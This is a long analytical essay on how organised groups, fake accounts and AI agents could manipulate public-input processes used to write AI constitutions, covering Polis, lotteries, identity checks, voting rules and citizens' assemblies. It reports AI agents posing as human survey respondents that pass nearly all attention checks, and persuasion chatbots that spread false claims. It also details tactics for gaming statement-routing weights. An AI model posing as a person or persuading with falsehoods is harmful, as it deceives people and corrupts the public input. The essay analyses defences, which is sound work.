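The timing of arrivals does not distinguish real supporters from fake ones either. The largest Polis conversation in Gelauff's collection came from Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement that asked its early supporters in 2018 what it should stand for. It drew 33,547 participants, and 26% of the responses came in the first 24 hours. A convener who treated every sudden spike as an attack would have excluded real supporters. Gelauff discarded only two of 271 conversations over concerns about vote integrity. This is only mild evidence that crude manipulation of Polis is rare, because he could study only conversations with public data, and a careful bloc would leave little for him to notice.

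Open calls also tend to attract regulars. *vTaiwan* mentions a cohort of volunteers who took part in most of the platform's polls, which averaged about 1,000 participants each. Polis excludes anyone who votes on fewer than seven comments, because their views are hard to place. In the Uber case this rule removed roughly 500 people. Members of an organised bloc will readily vote on seven comments, so the rule hardly affects them and mainly raises the share of participants who care a lot.

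*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* treats the lack of payment in the Uber case as a strength, because nobody felt coerced into taking part. Not paying people is closer to a weakness when the aim is to resist capture, since Olson's argument implies that mostly people with a stake in the answer will take part without pay.

### Paid panels

To influence a paid panel, a bloc has to put accounts on the survey company's list, pass the screening and wait for invitations. Until recently it also needed a person to fill in each survey. Companies include attention checks, such as an instruction to tick "strongly disagree" halfway down a list, to catch people and programs that are not reading the questions.

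In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that an AI agent can answer surveys while posing as a person. The agent takes on an invented character with an age, education, income and political views, and keeps its answers consistent with them. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks. Each completed survey cost about five cents, while a human respondent typically earns about $1.50. Westwood calculated that adding between 10 and 52 such respondents to any of seven major national polls before the 2024 US presidential election would have changed which candidate was ahead.

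Those polls were very close, so the last finding applies more to close contests than to surveys in general. Adding 52 fake respondents would hardly change the result for a principle with 85% support. The finding about attention checks matters more for AI values, because the public-input processes of Anthropic, OpenAI and the Meaning Alignment Institute all recruited people online. Nobody has published evidence that AI agents took part in any of them. The 2023 experiment predates practical agents of this kind, but a convener who used the same recruitment today could not assume that everyone in the sample was human.

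Polis makes the problem worse, since it normally lets people vote on as many statements as they like. Suppose 50 of the 1,002 participants in the 2023 process had been AI agents. The real participants cast about 38 votes each, so the remaining 952 would have cast about 132 votes on each of the 275 statements. Agents don't get bored, so all 50 could vote on every statement. They would then supply 27% of the votes on each, despite being only 5% of the participants. If they all backed a statement that 60% of the real participants supported, its support would rise to 71%, which could easily carry it over a cut-off. If the convener capped everyone at 38 votes, the same agents would add about seven votes to each statement and raise its support to only 62%. The cap would lose some information from the most willing human participants, but that seems a small loss.

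Panels can fill up with AI agents even when no organised group is involved, because a person who earns $1.50 for five cents' worth of computing has a reason to run hundreds of them. Agents run for money would have no agenda, but their answers would still come from a language model. In a survey about how AI systems should behave, some of the answers counted as the public's would then reflect views already present in language models, and a developer who trained on the results would be training a model on those same views.

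Better attention checks are unlikely to work for long, since each new model is better at passing them. Changing how people join the panel looks more promising. Some survey organisations recruit by posting letters to randomly chosen addresses and do not let anyone volunteer, so an outsider cannot add accounts to the list. This costs much more per person than an online panel and does not stop an invited person from using a chatbot to answer, but it limits each household to a small share of the answers.

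### Selection by lot

Citizens' assemblies, which bring together perhaps 100 people to discuss a public question over several weekends, usually choose their members in two stages. The organisers invite thousands of randomly chosen households, and a small fraction volunteer. A computer then draws members from the volunteers to meet quotas for age, education, region and other traits. A bloc gains an advantage in the first stage if its members volunteer more often than other people, and in the second if they lie about those traits.

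Lying about their background can improve volunteers' chances of selection because volunteers are not a cross-section of the public. Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for 100 places, and 900 of them have degrees. To match the population, a quota reserves 60 places for people without degrees. Each of the 100 volunteers without a degree has a 60% chance of a place, while each graduate has a chance of about 4%. Twenty graduates from the same campaign could expect about one place between them if they told the truth. If all 20 claimed to have no degree, they would compete for the 60 places with the 100 volunteers who really have none, and could expect to win ten.

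In *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (2024), Flanigan, Procaccia and colleagues proved that Leximin, a widely used algorithm for this kind of draw, is highly manipulable. Leximin gives the volunteer with the worst odds the best chance that the quotas allow, then does the same for the volunteer with the next worst odds, and so on. Because it does much less to limit the highest chances, some combination of traits can make a seat nearly certain, and a volunteer can falsely claim that combination.

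Their alternative minimises the sum of each volunteer's chance of selection raised to a power p, so a higher p penalises large chances more heavily. They proved that the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks as the number of volunteers, n, grows, at a rate of 1/n^(1−1/p). With p = 2, a hundredfold increase in volunteers cuts the possible gain by a factor of about 10, and with a very large p the factor approaches 100. Experiments on data from eight real selections agreed with the theory.

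The example with the graduates illustrates this. If ten times as many people volunteered in the same proportions, a graduate who lied would have about a 6% chance of selection instead of 60%, and the 20 campaigners would expect about one seat between them. So the easiest way to protect a lottery is to recruit more volunteers. Protecting against liars can also make the lottery less fair. In later work, Baharav and Flanigan showed that the most manipulation-resistant rule, which keeps the highest chance of selection as low as possible, can leave some honest volunteers with almost no chance. They proposed a compromise that limits both extremes.

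Organisers can also check some of what people claim. A passport proves someone's age and a utility bill proves their address, but it is hard to prove that somebody does not have a degree. No document shows how worried a person is about AI, or their political leaning, which the moral graph trial used to balance its sample. Quotas on opinions therefore make it easy for members of a bloc to get in by lying, and organisers might do better to set quotas only on traits they can verify.

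No published process has used a lottery of this kind to write an AI system's constitution. The evidence on lying comes from mathematics and simulations on real volunteer data, so it doesn't show whether volunteers actually lie. Most people have little reason to lie to get into a weekend of meetings, but a company with a financial stake in a chatbot's principles might find 20 who would.

### Checking that each participant is a person

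The most direct defence against fakes is to make each participant prove that they are one person taking part once. Gelauff notes that Polis lets the convener decide whether to require this. People can log in with a social media account or through the convener's own identity records, or take part with no check.

Sending a code to each participant's mobile phone is the lightest check worth having. It would have defeated the net neutrality fraud, because the codes would have gone to the people whose names the companies had stolen. It does less against a bloc willing to pay, since resellers rent out phone numbers in bulk, often for less than a dollar each, so 500 accounts would cost a few hundred dollars. It also shuts out people who share a phone, and it means the convener can store people's phone numbers with their views on abortion or religion.

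Government identity documents are far harder to fake in quantity, but requiring them excludes people who have none and may frighten off others. Someone in a country that punishes dissent would be unwise to hand over a passport before saying how a chatbot should discuss the government. This matters for international processes such as the Collective Intelligence Project's, whose rounds have covered more than 60 countries. Requiring documents everywhere would probably drive away honest minorities before determined manipulators, who can pay people to lend their documents.

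Proof of personhood is meant to be as strong as an identity check without recording who someone is. An issuer checks once that someone is a real person who has not enrolled before, and gives them a digital credential. The person can then prove to any website that they hold a valid credential without revealing which one. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for such a system. The issuer should give each person only one credential, and nobody should be able to link a person's activity on different services, even if the services and the issuer share their data. Each service sees a different pseudonym for the same person, so it can refuse a second vote without learning who cast the first.

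Most of the privacy risk then comes at enrolment. The best-known scheme, World, scans people's irises, and regulators in several countries, including Spain and Kenya, have ordered it to stop. A system that relied on passports would exclude people without one. A credential also doesn't show that the person who enrolled is the one answering, because people can sell or lend credentials or let an AI agent answer under them.

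With any identity check, a convener can keep the list of verified people separate from the votes. Publishing the votes lets outsiders recheck the count, but it could expose the voters if the two are linked. No identity check stops a union or fan club from sending 500 real members, or a company from recruiting 20 real people to lie in a lottery.

### Voting rules that tolerate fakes

A convener who cannot keep out every fake participant can choose a counting rule that limits the damage. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) notes that research on rules under which extra identities never help has mostly ended in proofs that such rules cannot exist. The paper builds on a less ambitious idea that Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon introduced in 2019, which is to treat the status quo differently from changes to it.

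The rule has to meet two conditions. *Safety* means that fakes cannot force a change that most genuine voters oppose. *Liveness* means that genuine voters can make a change they all want, even if every fake votes against it. A simple majority rule fails on safety as soon as fakes can tip a close vote. A unanimity rule is always safe because any genuine voter can block a change, but it fails on liveness because any fake can block one too.

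The solution is to require a supermajority whose size depends on the number of fake votes. Suppose there are 1,000 votes and the convener believes that at most 200 are fake. A proposal that passes with more than 600 votes must have more than 400 genuine supporters, a majority of the 800 genuine voters, even if all 200 fakes voted for it. A proposal that all 200 fakes oppose can still pass if more than 600 genuine voters support it.

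Let σ be the share of votes that are fake. The threshold for change has to be at least 1/2 + σ/2 to be safe. Genuine voters make up 1 − σ of the total, so the threshold has to be below 1 − σ for them to reach it. Both conditions can hold only if 1/2 + σ/2 is less than 1 − σ, so σ must be less than one third.

| Share of votes that are fake | Threshold needed for safety | Genuine support needed if every fake opposes |
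|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | impossible |

The table assumes that the convener set the threshold correctly for the true share of fakes. The rule becomes very conservative well before that share reaches one third. At 30% fakes, genuine voters must be nearly unanimous to change anything. In the net neutrality consultation, about 80% of the comments were fake, and no threshold could have made a vote among the commenters reliable. A tolerant rule can therefore only supplement identity checks, which must first reduce the fakes to a small minority.

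Low turnout makes this harder, because the rule counts only the votes cast and a bloc's fake voters always vote. Meir and colleagues mention a public budgeting vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. That is about 4,800 people, so 2,400 fake voters would have made up a third of the vote, despite being equal to less than 4% of the eligible population.

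People who don't vote might also disagree with those who do. If only half of the genuine voters take part, then even without any fakes, only a unanimous vote guarantees that a majority of the whole group is in favour. Meir and colleagues prove that no rule can improve on theirs if nothing is known about who doesn't vote. They get a better trade-off when participation is random, and an excellent one when a few randomly chosen people vote and everyone else's vote goes to the voter with the closest views. This is another reason to draw a random sample if the convener can afford one.

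These rules also need a status quo to favour. Shapiro and Talmon (2019) argue in *Reality-Aware Social Choice* that every ballot should include the option of changing nothing, because otherwise whoever writes the ballot can rule it out. They borrow an example with nine voters and three proposed changes. Four voters rank proposal C first, three rank A first and two rank B first, so C wins under a rule that counts first choices. But the five who did not choose C would all rather keep things as they are. A public-input process can produce this result even with no fake participants if it asks people which of several new principles they like best but never whether they want any of them.

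For a first constitution, the natural default is to leave a principle out, so a high threshold produces a short list. When a developer revises an existing document, the default is its current text, and raising the threshold protects that text from the real public as well as from fake participants. A company that wanted to keep an unpopular principle would have good reason to overestimate the number of fakes, and participants could not easily tell whether its estimate was honest. The convener could reduce that temptation by having someone outside the company estimate the share of fakes and set the threshold before voting starts.

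## Which statements people get to vote on

Any voting rule, including one that tolerates fakes, can only choose among the statements that people vote on. Somebody has to write those statements and decide which to let through, and in a large process software selects which ones each person sees. A group that influences any of these steps can shape the result before the votes are counted.

Gelauff's study of Polis is the fullest record of these steps in practice. It examines 119 conversations in detail, each with at least 100 voters and a clear start and end. These conversations show how much design matters, but they were ordinary consultations, not tests of attacks, so any conclusion about blocs is an inference from their design.

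### How Polis chooses the next statement

A Polis participant sees one short statement at a time and votes agree, disagree or pass. Participants cannot choose which statement comes next, but they can add their own, up to 140 characters each. The convener writes the opening statements, called seeds, and can approve or reject those that participants add. The median participant casts 28 votes in about four minutes, and few come back.

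The order of statements matters most when there are far more of them than anyone will read. In the 64 conversations that Gelauff calls open-ended, the median number of statements was 208 and the median participant voted on 15% of them, so software chose most of the statements each person voted on. In another 48 conversations, the convener kept the list short enough for the median participant to vote on 93% of it. The order hardly mattered in those, but the convener's decisions about which statements to admit mattered a great deal.

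The software draws each statement at random, but some have a better chance than others. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, a guide from the non-profit behind Polis, the draw favours statements that help to place people on the map of opinion, that might produce consensus, and that are new. It disfavours those that many people pass on. Gelauff worked out the formula from the source code:

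weight = ((1 − p) × a × (E + 1) × N)²

Here a is roughly the share of responses that were "agree", and p the share that were "pass". For a statement with S responses, including A agrees and P passes, a = (A + 1)/(S + 2) and p = (P + 1)/(S + 2), so both start at one half. E measures how far the statement lies from the centre of the opinion map, a distance that is greater for statements that divide people. N is a bonus for new statements, equal to 1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5). It falls from 9 to 5 after five responses and 3 after ten, and approaches 1.

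The formula gives these weights when E is zero:

| Responses so far | Weight |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1 |
| 5, all agree | 13.5 |
| 5, all disagree | 0.37 |
| 5, all pass | 0.01 |
| 20, evenly split between agree and disagree | 0.51 |
| 30, all agree | 1.1 |
| 30, all disagree | 0.001 |

A new statement is about ten times as likely to be shown as an evenly split one with 20 votes. In a conversation with one new statement and 100 of these evenly split ones, a newcomer would see the new one first about 9% of the time, compared with 1% if every statement had the same chance.

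The first few responses to a statement then greatly affect how often people see it. Five agrees give a statement nearly 1,300 times the weight that five passes would. In the same conversation, a statement that five people pass on at the start has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the first one a newcomer sees, so people could cast thousands of votes before it gets a handful of views. This can happen without any manipulation, since people pass on what they don't understand. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges a debate about whether technical language puts expert opinions at a disadvantage.

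Agreement also counts for far more than disagreement. Gelauff calculates that, at the same E, a statement with ten agrees has 121 times the weight of one with ten disagrees, and with 30 votes instead of ten the ratio is 961. Wording can therefore affect how often a question comes up. Suppose 80% of people think a chatbot should give its opinion on politics when asked. After 30 votes with no passes, "The AI should give its opinion on politics" would have about 13 times the weight of "The AI should not give its opinion on politics", although both measure the same opinion.

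Showing a statement less often makes the share of people who agree with it easier to shift, though it does not change that share by itself. If 85% of 140 voters agree with a statement and ten members of a bloc then vote against it, agreement falls to 79%. If only 20 people have voted and 85% of them agree, the same ten votes lower agreement to 57%.

### What an early bloc could and could not do

Participants cannot choose the next statement, so a bloc cannot send its members straight to a rival's statement to vote it down. If a conversation already has 200 statements and each member casts about 30 votes, only around one in seven members will see any particular statement, unless its weight is unusually high.

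The obstacle is much smaller at the start. The median conversation opened with 23 seed statements, so someone who arrives first and casts 28 votes can vote on all of them and on whatever the next few arrivals add. A bloc whose members all arrived in the first hour would supply many of the early responses to almost every statement, without having to choose which ones they voted on. It could raise the weight of some statements and lower that of others when each response counts most. The bloc's own statements would also start with the bonus for new ones.

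A group member could also get around the obstacle by voting on every statement. At the pace Gelauff recorded, voting on all 208 statements in a typical open-ended conversation would take about half an hour, which few ordinary participants would do but a committed member might. A cap on votes per person would prevent this, and would also limit AI agents on a survey panel.

Anyone who can add many statements at once can exploit the bonus. If a bloc added 50 new statements to a conversation with 100 evenly split ones, the new ones would make up about 83% of newcomers' first cards until responses accumulated. This works only where statements appear without the convener's approval, and a convener could also prevent it by limiting how many statements each person may add.

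None of these weights applied between March 2025 and July 2026, because a bug gave every statement the same chance of being shown. A convener who relied on the published description during that time would have been wrong about how Polis was choosing statements. Polis also gave statements equal chances until January 2018, so the 2015 Uber consultation ran without the formula. Anthropic's 2023 experiment took place while the formula was working, but it used a modified version of Polis.

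Giving every statement an equal chance of being shown stops an early bloc from burying statements, but it doesn't help good ideas that arrive late. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment. In his data, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author drew more agreement than disagreement. If that share was much lower while the bug was active, the formula probably caused some of the apparent consensus.

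### What the convener lets in

Polis' *Seed Comments* advises conveners to write seeds on both sides of an issue. Disagreements made up 29% of votes on seeds but 17% of votes on participants' statements. One possible reason is that conveners deliberately include contested positions, while participants write things they expect others to like. If so, much of the recorded disagreement depends on which seeds the convener writes, and a convener who seeds only agreeable statements will find a consensus.

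Conveners can also add statements after voting begins, and 61% did so. The median number was nine, but one convener added 1,247.

The convener chooses between strict moderation, which hides each participant's statement until a moderator approves it, and permissive moderation, which shows it at once and lets a moderator remove it later. Of the 115 conversations with a known setting, 59 were strict. Moderators rejected many statements under either setting. In the 112 conversations that Gelauff classified as open-ended or short, participants submitted 37,366 statements, of which moderators approved 38%, rejected 45% and left the rest undecided.

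He compared 1,212 rejected statements that had received at least ten votes from other participants with accepted statements from the same conversations. The rejected statements drew about 9 percentage points less agreement, mostly because more people passed on them, and the rise in disagreement was not statistically significant. So moderators seem mostly to have removed statements that people found unclear or irrelevant, rather than unpopular opinions. But the comparison covers only statements that participants saw before a moderator removed them, and leaves out any that strict moderators blocked from the start.

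Polis does not tell participants whether a moderator accepted their statement, so they cannot tell whether it was rejected or just shown to few voters. The guidelines also leave much to moderators' judgement. The University of Melbourne's *Polis conversation moderation*, a protocol for its own conversations, lists factual claims that are hard to verify as grounds for rejection. That rule would stop a bloc from spreading an invented statistic, but it would also stop a parent from reporting that a chatbot gave her son dangerous advice.

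Sensible moderation rules can favour whoever submits first. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* recommends rejecting duplicates to save participants' time. In its example, a moderator who has accepted "We need better traffic management" should reject "Traffic management has been really bad". Moderators should keep both if the difference in meaning matters, but they have to notice it. In a list of principles for an AI system, the exact wording can be most of what is at stake. If an organised group submits its preferred wording in the first hour, moderators may reject a later, fairer version as a duplicate.

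The deadline for new statements has a similar effect. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* describes ending submissions halfway through a two-week conversation, because statements that arrive just before the close collect few votes. This makes the remaining votes more reliable. However, people who hear about the conversation in its second week cannot submit statements, while a group that planned its campaign in advance can submit them before the deadline.

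Polis does not let conveners edit statements, so a convener who wants to correct one has to reject it and submit a new version as a seed. The votes on the original then drop out of the analysis. Gelauff found traces of this practice. Of the seeds added during a conversation, 9.8% closely resembled a participant's earlier statement, while only 0.2% resembled a later one. The exported data do not link the two versions, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the convener fixed a typo or changed the meaning.

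The study is less useful for recognising deliberate interference, because Gelauff does not describe what was wrong with the two conversations he dropped over vote integrity. A moderator who had joined a bloc would not need these tactics, and their rejections would probably look ordinary in the records.

### The filter in Anthropic's 2023 experiment

Huang and colleagues started Anthropic's conversation with 21 seed statements, seven of them based on principles in the company's existing constitution. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. The team tried to include a range of views in the seeds, such as that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities and that it should protect free speech even when the content is offensive.

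They think the seeds were unlikely to have materially affected the result, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were more likely to see the seeds. This argument is reasonable for votes but weaker for what people wrote, since the team used seeds because examples changed what people proposed. When fewer than 30 statements were available, the 30-vote minimum dropped to the number available, so the first people to submit statements had read all 21 seeds and little else. Some of the overlap between the public's list and Anthropic's own may have come from this early exposure, though seven seeds could explain only a small part of it.

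Moderation had a much larger effect, removing about three-quarters of the submissions. The team decided in advance to remove duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. It rewrote statements where it could, so "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users."

They judged the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant, among others, because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was a fair technical reason in 2023, but whether an AI system should report its users is a serious question of values, and an AI agent with email access can now do so. Participants who cared about the question could not vote on it because of a judgement about relevance.

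Filtering this heavily is a strong defence against a flood of near-identical statements, because a hundred copies become one. But it makes the result depend on hundreds of small decisions by a few people. The team recognised this and published its criteria, with examples of how it merged statements.

The 30-vote minimum was meant to reduce duplicates and nonsense. It does little to protect against a bloc, since 30 votes take about four minutes. In an open call it might exclude more sincere people than campaigners, because the median participant in Gelauff's conversations stopped at 28 votes. It would exclude fewer sincere people than that median suggests, since only 16% of participants wrote a statement, and those were probably the more engaged ones.

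### Simulated floods of arguments

Researchers have tested flooding in simulations of deliberative polls, in which people read arguments for and against a proposal before they vote. When there are too many arguments to read, software picks a list for each voter, much as Polis picks the next statement to show. The simulations used no real people and did not cover principles for AI systems.

Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, simulated electorates of mostly 1,000 voters who arrived one after another. Each voter saw up to 20 arguments for each side, then voted. Half endorsed an argument from the list, a tenth wrote a new one, and the rest gave no reason. Those who gave an argument could also link it to others as a rebuttal or as support. Each side had 30 possible reasons, and the main measure was coverage, the share of the reasons already raised that appeared in a voter's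 list.

The software ranked arguments by their endorsements, plus credit for the endorsements of any argument they linked to, so an argument that rebutted a popular claim rose in the list. The researchers compared a flat rule, which gave full credit for every link, with an author-count rule, which based a link's credit on the number of different people who had asserted it, divided by the number of voters on that side.

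They then added coalitions of between 5% and 25% of the electorate, spread evenly through the order of arrival. Each member was a verified person with one vote, so this tested what an organised group could do without fake voters.

When coalition members wrote ordinary arguments and linked them to the most endorsed argument on their side, coverage stayed the same at every coalition size. But coverage only measures whether voters see a variety of reasons. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the tactic does get the coalition's own arguments seen, which might be all that a campaign wants. They regard this as the system working as intended, since an argument that builds on a popular point arguably deserves attention.

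Flooding did serious damage. Every member wrote an argument based on the same two reasons and linked it to the most endorsed arguments. These are the results for a proposal to guarantee housing, food and emergency healthcare:

| Coalition's share of voters | Coverage, flat rule | Coverage, author-count rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81% | 82% |
| 5% | 60% | 71% |
| 10% | 44% | 61% |
| 15% | 34% | 52% |
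| 20% | 28% | 44% |
| 25% | 23% | 38% |

The damage was uneven, which the averages don't show. With a 15% coalition and the author-count rule, average coverage was about 52%, but 58% of voters saw fewer than half of the reasons on at least one side. Under the flat rule, 94% of voters did.

Repetition caused most of the harm, rather than heavy participation. In a control, coalition members wrote and linked just as much but chose their reasons independently. When they made up a quarter of the electorate, they reduced coverage only to 75%, compared with 37% for the coalition that repeated itself.

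The author-count rule helped at every coalition size, and having members sign one another's links did not get around it. Joint signatures give each link more credit, but members who sign someone else's argument are not writing separate ones. When a 25% coalition worked in groups of 50, it submitted 10 arguments instead of about 250, and coverage recovered to 76%. Joint signatures also leave a conspicuous pattern in the public record.

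However, the author-count rule mostly repairs a weakness that the link credit created. Against a 25% coalition, the author-count rule kept coverage at 37%, while a ranking that ignored links and counted only endorsements kept it at 44%, as did a random list. But useful arguments were scattered through the random list, so its first five covered 19% of the reasons, compared with 32% for the ranked list, and many people read only the first five.

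When the researchers made 70% of new arguments empty or misplaced, with no coalition present, link credit raised coverage by 4 to 6 percentage points, because weak arguments attracted few endorsements and rarely linked to popular ones. A convener would have to decide whether to expect careless participants or organised ones.

An earlier version of the simulator, described in *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator* (Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues, 2026), gave milder results. A 25% flood reduced coverage to 46% under the author-count rule and 34% under the flat one. The two rules ranked in the same order, but the size of the damage evidently depends on details of the model. Both versions assume that voters' opinions never change, so they show what people would see but not how they would vote.

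Spreading the coalition evenly through the order of arrival also matters, because it removes the advantage of being early. Alssadi and colleagues warn that if attackers come first, their endorsements can build on one another, and neither identity checks nor the author-count rule prevents this. They propose, but did not test, a novelty filter that would merge a new argument or leave it off the lists if its reasons are already fully represented.

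Polis moderators do something similar by hand when they reject duplicates. Automating this is hard because a chatbot can express one reason in a hundred different ways, and whoever decides that two arguments are the same gains some of the power that flooding the vote would give. For that reason, Syed and colleagues refuse to let the ranking software read the arguments at all. They want a published rule whose results any participant can recalculate from public records.

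Their simulator saves each voter's list before the vote, so outsiders can later reconstruct who saw what. Polis exports don't record what each participant saw or when moderators acted, and Gelauff recommends that platforms keep such records. With them, outsiders could check whether a principle failed in a public-input process because people rejected it or because hardly anyone had the chance to vote on it.

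## Influencing participants during deliberation

Unlike participants in Polis, who never talk to one another, members of a citizens' assembly or the smaller citizens' jury hear evidence, question speakers and debate for days before they recommend anything. An organised group can seek a particular recommendation by influencing what members hear and come to believe, without controlling any votes. The best-documented cases concern recycling and climate policy, and the large experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions, so applying either to AI values is an inference.

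### Boycotting the forum

*When the Forum Meets Interest Politics* (Hendriks, 2006) examines four cases of how groups with a stake in a decision respond to forums of randomly chosen citizens. Their responses ranged from cooperation to "disruptive disengagement". Groups were most likely to support a forum when the political situation gave them a practical reason to argue their case in public, which groups with direct access to the minister usually lack.

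*Institutions of Deliberative Democratic Processes and Interest Groups* (Hendriks, 2002) describes one case of disengagement in detail. In February 2001, a jury of 11 randomly selected people in New South Wales spent three days considering whether the state should require a refundable deposit on drinks containers. Environment groups and local councils supported the deposit, and the drinks and packaging industries opposed it. The organisers invited both sides to help prepare the briefing papers and to address the jury.

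By the fourth preparatory meeting, the two sides were no longer listening to each other. The industry groups attacked the organisers' competence, argued that their own market surveys already showed what the public thought, and lobbied the state premier and the environment minister. The government continued to support the jury, and the industry groups withdrew a week before it met.

After the industry left, the organisers thought that a jury which heard only its opponents would look biased, so they stopped those groups from presenting as well. Officials and academics explained the arguments instead, and the jurors were frustrated that they could not question the people involved.

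The industry probably gained little else. It had expected the jurors to see it as the villain, but many of them were business people, and their recommendations took commercial concerns into account. Hendriks managed the public research for the review that ran the jury, so she was writing about critics of her own project, but an independent evaluator also judged the process a success.

A convener can make a boycott less attractive by announcing in advance what will happen if a group pulls out. For example, someone else could present the group's published arguments while the other speakers go ahead as planned. An AI company that boycotted a consultation on chatbots would then lose its own chance to speak without disrupting the consultation.

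### Experts and activists at the French climate convention

France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate was much larger, with 150 people selected by lot. They met for seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020 to propose ways of cutting the country's greenhouse gas emissions by 40% by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". *Les frontières négociées des assemblées citoyennes* (Gaborit, Jeanpierre and Rozencwajg, 2022) draws on observations of the whole process by a team of more than 40 researchers.

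A governance committee chose the speakers. One of its two chairs, the diplomat Laurence Tubiana, also ran the European Climate Foundation, which funds climate projects. Similar shares of the speakers came from companies (22.6%) and non-governmental organisations (21%), but the committee did not try to cover every position because the subject was too broad. The members of the transport group proposed speakers, including the head of the oil company Total. The organisers then gave them a largely different list of suitable experts.

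Some experts had far more influence than the speakers did. A support group of specialists, which the organisers had not fully planned, rated the members' proposals for impact and recommended rewording some and dropping others. One specialist joined after the committee noticed a talk he had given as an outside speaker. Another told the observers that people imagine 150 citizens deliberating, when the specialists were there at nine the night before, filling in a document. Gaborit and colleagues do not suggest that a lobby had placed anyone in the group, but a lobby that did so would have gained much more influence than it could from a 20-minute talk.

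Members sometimes pushed back. From the second weekend they firmly rejected a carbon tax and openly rejected the arguments of an economist who defended it. Some suspected a hidden agenda to get them to approve a measure that the yellow vests, a protest movement set off partly by fuel taxes, had already refused. This shows that members can notice what looks like steering. It is weaker evidence of good judgement, because who wants a policy is a poor guide to whether it is sound. An opponent of an idea could exploit this suspicion by spreading a rumour that the organisers favour it.

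Lobbying took place both in scheduled sessions and outside them. During the third weekend, members met lobbyists and other professionals in small groups for 20 minutes at a time, in a session the organisers called "speed dating". Between sessions, climate activists tried to interest members in carbon quotas for air travel, a subject missing from the convention's initial questions. They talked to members at evening drinks where members reported on their progress, and some activists went to the members' hotel. People from one campaign collective wore badges marked "Organisers".

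The governance committee had encouraged members to talk to outsiders. After the push for quotas, a committee member who was close to environmental networks asked the activists to stop trying to influence members. The limit on lobbying therefore came only partway through the convention and relied on one person's willingness to restrain her own side. A rule set before the first session, with a public log of members' contacts, would not depend on one person's willingness to act.

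Informal lobbying also reaches some members more than others. Gaborit and colleagues found that the people most active outside the sessions tended to speak most and take the initiative during them. A group that won over the 20 most active members would therefore influence more than 20 votes.

### Pressure once the members have finished

Businesses do not seem to have taken the French Citizens' Climate Convention very seriously until it published 149 proposals in June 2020 and President Macron promised to send all but three to parliament "without filters". According to *Who's after the French "Citizens' Climate Convention"?* (Verheecke and Petitjean, 2021), a report for a French corporate watchdog, car makers, airlines, agrochemical firms and advertisers then began a large campaign through ministries and the press. The civil aviation authority estimated in an unpublished study that a green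 tax on air fares would cost €3 billion and 70,000 jobs. A motorists' association that got about two-thirds of its budget from corporate donations claimed over 400,000 signatures against the "anti-driver" measures. The aerospace company Safran invited some convention members to visit a factory.

Some critics attacked the members. The head of a farming union publicly questioned whether they had written their own proposals, and commentators said the assembly had been manipulated. Such accusations are easy to make, and activists' lobbying outside the programme made them more believable.

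The government's bill of February 2021 dropped some proposals, postponed others and made some compulsory measures voluntary. Verheecke and Petitjean blame lobbying, though the pandemic had also hit airlines and car makers hard, which gave the government its own reasons to be lenient with them. *Policy impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) gives a more favourable account, in which members brought several new ideas into the political debate and detailed recommendations got more of a response. The European Climate Foundation commissioned that study, so neither account comes from a disinterested party. The two accounts are compatible, since a proposal can enter the debate and still be weakened.

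The industries did not need to change the members' minds, because the members did not have the final say. A public-input process has the same weakness if its result goes to a developer's internal review. A company or government with access to that review could influence the outcome there without persuading the participants.

### Chatbots that set out to persuade

Until recently, a group that wanted to persuade 150 people, or 1,000, had to find enough persuasive speakers. Language models remove that limit. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues judged in 2024 that the models wrote persuasive messages at roughly human level, and later experiments have found them well above it.

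In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position out of 100 before and after. In a conversation of about nine minutes, the average set-up moved people 9.4 points further than a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had started out opposed.

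Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Presenting many facts worked better than telling stories or appealing to moral values, and tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. About 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive set-ups were false or misleading, compared with 16% on average. The researchers made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so an organised group would not need a large developer's permission to use one.

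Opinions about election candidates seem harder to change, at least in the United States. The *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* describes an experiment in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk to a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The health site The Doctor Will See You Now reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale and the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.51 points, while shifts among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles were about ten points. Participants knew the model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

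*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points. The models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

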